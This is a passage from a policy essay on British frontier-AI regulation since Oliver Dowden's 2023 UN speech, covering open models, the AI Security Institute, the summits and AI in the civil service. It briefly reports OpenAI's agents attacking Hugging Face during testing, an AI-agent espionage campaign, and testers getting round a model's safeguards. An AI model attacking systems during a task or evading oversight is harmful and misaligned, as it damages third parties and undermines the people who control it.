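The two views are compatible if the bar for restriction is high but some models could still meet it. A government could leave most open models alone and restrict one only when tests show that it gives serious help with, say, a biological attack. Clifford told MPs that testers can examine a chatbot through its chat window, but that they need the whole model if the developer plans to release it, because users will be able to change it. Dowden did not say which results would justify a restriction, and Britain had no law that let ministers stop a release.

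Open models have stayed close behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cyber security. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the general gap using benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. He found that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between open models and the frontier is probably larger.

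Epoch AI's figure of six or seven months is a short time for someone with Dowden's fears. If a company finds that its new model is good at hacking and limits who can use it, defenders have roughly that long to repair their systems before anyone can download a similar model.

But China's lead in open models also makes his high bar easier to defend, at least for Britain acting alone. A British restriction would burden British start-ups, while a determined criminal could still download a Chinese model from a foreign website. To keep dangerous models from criminals, Britain would need an agreement that included China, and Wu had also defended open release at Bletchley.

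## Whether British policy followed the warning about regulation

Dowden told the UN that governments should write rules while AI was still developing, that Britain's testing team should become permanent, and that one summit a year would be too slow. By December 2026, Parliament had not passed a law on frontier AI. Britain had a well-funded testing body, but it had no legal power over developers, and the gaps between summits had grown longer.

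### Rules written alongside the technology

The government had chosen its approach to regulation six months before Dowden spoke. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, so the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices and the data protection regulator with AI that used personal information. Ministers proposed no new regulator and no immediate law, though they expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles.

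Regulating AI by sector works reasonably well once somebody has put AI to a particular use. It works badly for the extreme risks Dowden described, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector and can do harm before anyone adopts it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, in which a regulator of banks or hospitals would have had no reason to be involved.

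In August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a "tightly-focussed" AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. The committee warned that Britain might otherwise go three years without new legislation while the EU and others set the standard.

Sunak disagreed, saying in a speech on 26 October that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The King's Speech contained no AI bill, and Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee not to expect one that session. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government kept the principles voluntary and gave regulators £10 million to build expertise. It also conceded that every country would eventually have to legislate, once understanding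 of the risks had matured.

Dowden publicly warned that regulation was falling behind, then sat in a cabinet that passed no AI law in its remaining nine months. Sunak's reply has some force, because a detailed law written in 2023 would have been about chatbots and would probably have done little to regulate thousands of agents working together. But some duties don't require much understanding of the technology. Parliament could have required developers to report serious incidents and let government testers in before a release, and both duties would have helped officials understand the models. Sunak's argument could also justify waiting indefinitely, because the models change every few months. The February 2024 response gave no date for a bill and only general conditions for introducing one.

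In its 2024 manifesto, Labour went further and promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government was still committed to legislation and hoped to start a public consultation by the end of the year, according to Westminster Brief. No bill followed, and in May 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied by describing progress on the government's plan for AI growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Two weeks later the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called for a bill "now", in a debate also published by Parallel Parliament.

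Labour did legislate on narrower harms. Narayan told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 let ministers bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, then pointed out that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced more than three million sexualised images. The new powers resemble the retrospective regulation Dowden criticised, since the harm was already visible.

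In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, recommended banning the most dangerous uses of AI, regulating others according to risk, and stopping developers from passing liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Britain then had at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

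The committee, however, wanted a different law from the one Dowden's speech implied. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, and it credited the government with "important steps" on national security. A bill that met its main demands could still leave a developer free to release a model that helps with biological weapons. The extreme risks Dowden warned about need rules for developers before release, while the committee's examples, such as profiling prisoners and disciplining workers, mostly concern how AI is used afterwards.

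Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complained that the government had not responded. The campaigners seem to have missed the reply or written the letter before it came.

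### Burnham's choice

At the UN in September 2026, Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

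At home, ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan thought there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism".

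On 30 November Burnham set out four principles to a committee of senior MPs. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". When asked about a domestic AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter found no timetable for a law.

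There is a good case for this order, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and British law alone can't govern what they do in California or Hangzhou. If Britain made demands that no other country made, companies might release their models late in Britain or not at all.

But the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes for agreement is in November 2027, more than four years after Dowden's speech, and Trump has already shown how hard it will be to persuade the United States. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then. The AI Security Institute warned him in a letter, quoted by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain about this. If the Institute is right, waiting for the G20 is risky.

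Britain could also require incident reports and access for testers at home while it negotiates abroad. Those duties would put two of Burnham's four principles into practice. It is much harder for Burnham than it was for Sunak in 2023 to say that officials do not yet understand the models, because the government has since spent three years testing them.

### The testing body

Dowden got most of what he wanted on this point. The government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute in time for the Bletchley summit. Labour kept the institute, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset".

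The Institute's funding has also grown. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) described another £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not give the Institute's share.

The Institute looks at whether models could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle listed these risks in his written statement on the Institute's new name (Parallel Parliament, 2025) and added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", which is close to Dowden's warning about misalignment. The Institute would test models from any country, whether open or closed.

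Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that deciding what counts as bias was not part of its work. The government had described AI safety more broadly in 2023. A week after Bletchley, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee he regarded unacceptable bias as a safety risk. The narrower remit is closer to the focus on extreme risks in Dowden's UN speech.

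Clifford also said that testers try to anticipate what a hostile user would do. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, he said the testers need to examine it after fine-tuning as well. They also had what Clifford called "logging-free access", which meant that companies would not use the testers' questions in any future version of the model. This matters because the questions may contain secrets about weapons.

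All of this depends on the developers' consent. In May 2024 the Commons committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some companies had not let the Institute test models before release. Access has since improved, and Narayan told MPs in May 2026 that the Institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

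A developer's consent to testing does not give the Institute power to stop a launch. The Institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same Anthropic model with different safeguards, before their launch. In a Lords debate on AI and national security on 16 June 2026, one peer said that the Institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for a law giving the Institute power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain.

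The minister did not agree to one. She said that the Institute's work had let officials advise companies and regulators on their defences, and that basic precautions would make many of the new abilities less effective. She added that sector regulators were "best placed" to know the risks in their own fields.

Her first point is good, because a warning before launch gives defenders time even if the launch goes ahead. Her second doesn't answer the question. A financial regulator knows about fraud in banking, but no sector regulator is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe to release.

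The American government had just used such a power. Another peer said that the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off users who were not US citizens, and the minister confirmed that both models were unavailable worldwide. Britain had tested the models in advance but could only advise, while the United States could have them withdrawn.

A British power to block launches would be weaker, since it would not stop them elsewhere. It could also damage the Institute's relations with developers, who might share less with a body that can punish them. Parliament could reduce that problem by giving the decision to a minister and leaving the Institute to report what it finds. The power would still be useful, because companies that want British customers would have a reason to fix problems before release, and the Institute would no longer depend on developers' invitations.

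Burnham's third principle would partly achieve this. He told MPs that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Liam Byrne, the Labour MP questioning him, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If that is true, the experts would also need the right to publish what they find, except for real secrets.

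The Institute may also lack the permanence Dowden needed. It has survived three prime ministers, but no act of Parliament sets out its duties. Kyle renamed it by ministerial decision, and a less interested minister could weaken it in the same way.

### Summits after Bletchley

Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that Britain had secured two more summits as checkpoints after six and twelve months. The first was in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, roughly on time, with Britain as co-host. The second was in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley. The next opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, a year after Paris, although Dowden had said that meeting once a year would be too slow.

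The Seoul summit kept much of the Bletchley summit's focus. Sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Several governments agreed to connect their safety institutes. The French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit and gave far more attention to investment, jobs and the public interest. India's AI Impact Summit was organised around "people, planet and progress". Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) shows that Narayan took part in events around it.

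Britain refused to sign the main declaration at the Paris summit. When MPs asked why the day after the summit, Kyle replied that national security was "an issue that we wanted to raise at the summit" and had prevented Britain from signing (Hansard, 2025). The United States did not sign either, so critics could reasonably suspect that Britain wanted to please Washington. But Kyle's explanation fits Dowden's priorities, since the declaration contained little about the security risks that Britain had called the first summit to discuss.

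More frequent meetings might not have helped much. The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises on safety, but they were voluntary, and the later summits covered subjects that more countries cared about. The scientific report that countries commissioned at Bletchley has done more to keep attention on the extreme risks. Kyle cited its 2025 edition when he renamed the Institute.

### AI as a way to shrink the civil service

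While Donelan's department dealt with regulation, Dowden used the Cabinet Office to spread AI through government. In November 2023 he announced the Incubator for AI, a "crack squad" of specialists based there. According to Global Government Forum's *AI key to 'transform productivity' of the civil service* (2024), it would have up to 30 staff and £5 million, and would help return the civil service to its pre-2016 size. The first projects covered welfare fraud, the asylum backlog, health, education and civil service reform.

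That December he told a government training conference that AI posed "huge risks" but offered "enormous opportunities", especially in the public sector. He said some officials wasted a working day each week on administration, and added that he did not mean "replacing real people with robots".

Two months later he was more direct about jobs, telling journalists that AI was "the only way" to reduce headcount sustainably, at a time when the government wanted to cut 66,000 posts. He planned to put £110 million into the Incubator and other emerging technology, and to expand the team to 70, as Markson (2024) reported in *Dowden: Embracing AI 'only sustainable route' to cutting civil service headcount*. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, because a department that does its paperwork faster can give its staff more useful work or employ fewer of them, and Dowden wanted to employ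 fewer.

The civil service union PCS objected. Its general secretary, Fran Heathcote, accepted that more AI was inevitable but opposed mass job losses and wanted workers to share the gains through shorter hours and higher pay. She also accused Dowden of wanting software "to judge and decide upon citizens", and said the union would try to ban systems that removed people from such decisions.

Heathcote overstated what Dowden wanted. He spoke of using AI for "dogsbody" work, and in 2023 he had promised that ministers would never hand their decisions to AI. But her demand for a human decision was sensible, because an asylum or benefits case depends on many smaller judgements and may never reach a minister. Software that sorts or summarises cases can affect the outcome even when an official signs the letter, especially if there are fewer officials to check it.

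Dowden's support for using AI in government doesn't contradict his warnings about frontier AI. A tool that summarises letters doesn't carry the risks he warned about, such as helping someone make a weapon, and he had argued at the UN that AI's success and its safety go together. He also spent similar amounts on adoption and safety, with £110 million for government use of AI and an original £100 million for the Taskforce.

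A cyber attack that takes down a department's software does more harm if the department relies more on that software and has fewer staff who know how to work without it. Dowden's plan therefore made GovAssure, his programme for checking departments' defences, more important. His argument about success and safety holds only if the government improves its defences as quickly as it adopts AI, but its defences have improved more slowly.

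### What Dowden has said since leaving office

As a backbench MP, Dowden has continued to speak about both the benefits and the risks of AI. In February 2025 he asked Kyle what he had discussed with Elon Musk and the US Department of Government Efficiency about using AI to find waste in public spending. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Dowden* attributes the question to him. Kyle replied that Dowden had been "asleep at the wheel".

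His most substantial comments came on 6 January 2026, in a debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as energy and water. In the speech, published on his website as *Oliver Warns of the Threat from Cyberattacks* (2026), he said cyber security had caused him more sleepless nights than any other part of his old job. He cited Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of what it called the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI agents. "We are only in the foothills of the risk posed by agentic AI," he said. He also urged ministers to use AI to sort incoming attacks and called for a wider debate about AI's effects on employment.

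In 2023 Dowden described agentic AI at the UN as if it already surpassed human understanding. His 2026 warning was more precise and rested on a real case. Written evidence to the UK Parliament quoted the 2026 warning in support of an amendment under which the AI Security Institute would be told about cyber incidents involving machine learning and look for patterns in them.

On 20 May 2026 he asked Narayan what contact the government had with frontier companies, "particularly Anthropic", now that their models were so good at finding flaws in software. He also asked whether ministers would change the cyber bill in response. Narayan said the bill already covered data centres and that the government would keep the matter under review.

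Dowden did not ask for a law on AI developers in either debate. In January he was wary of extending the cyber bill to more private companies, because a small business would find a huge act daunting. That worry is fair, but it doesn't justify exempting the few very large companies that build frontier models.

Dowden took a tougher view of government. Ian Murray, the minister in charge of the debate, had said that departments did not need to be in the bill because they would meet equivalent standards anyway. Dowden replied that ministers talk about cyber security until other priorities take over, and that the advantage of legal requirements was that "they force Ministers to think about it", as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026) shows. He said that about 40 per cent of the incidents the National Cyber Security Centre handled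 in his time had come from the public sector.

Eleven months later, after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham's government partly gave way and promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should cover government services. Dowden's argument also applies to the companies he had told the UN must not mark their own homework. If ministers need a legal duty to keep their attention on security, companies racing their rivals probably need such a duty even more.
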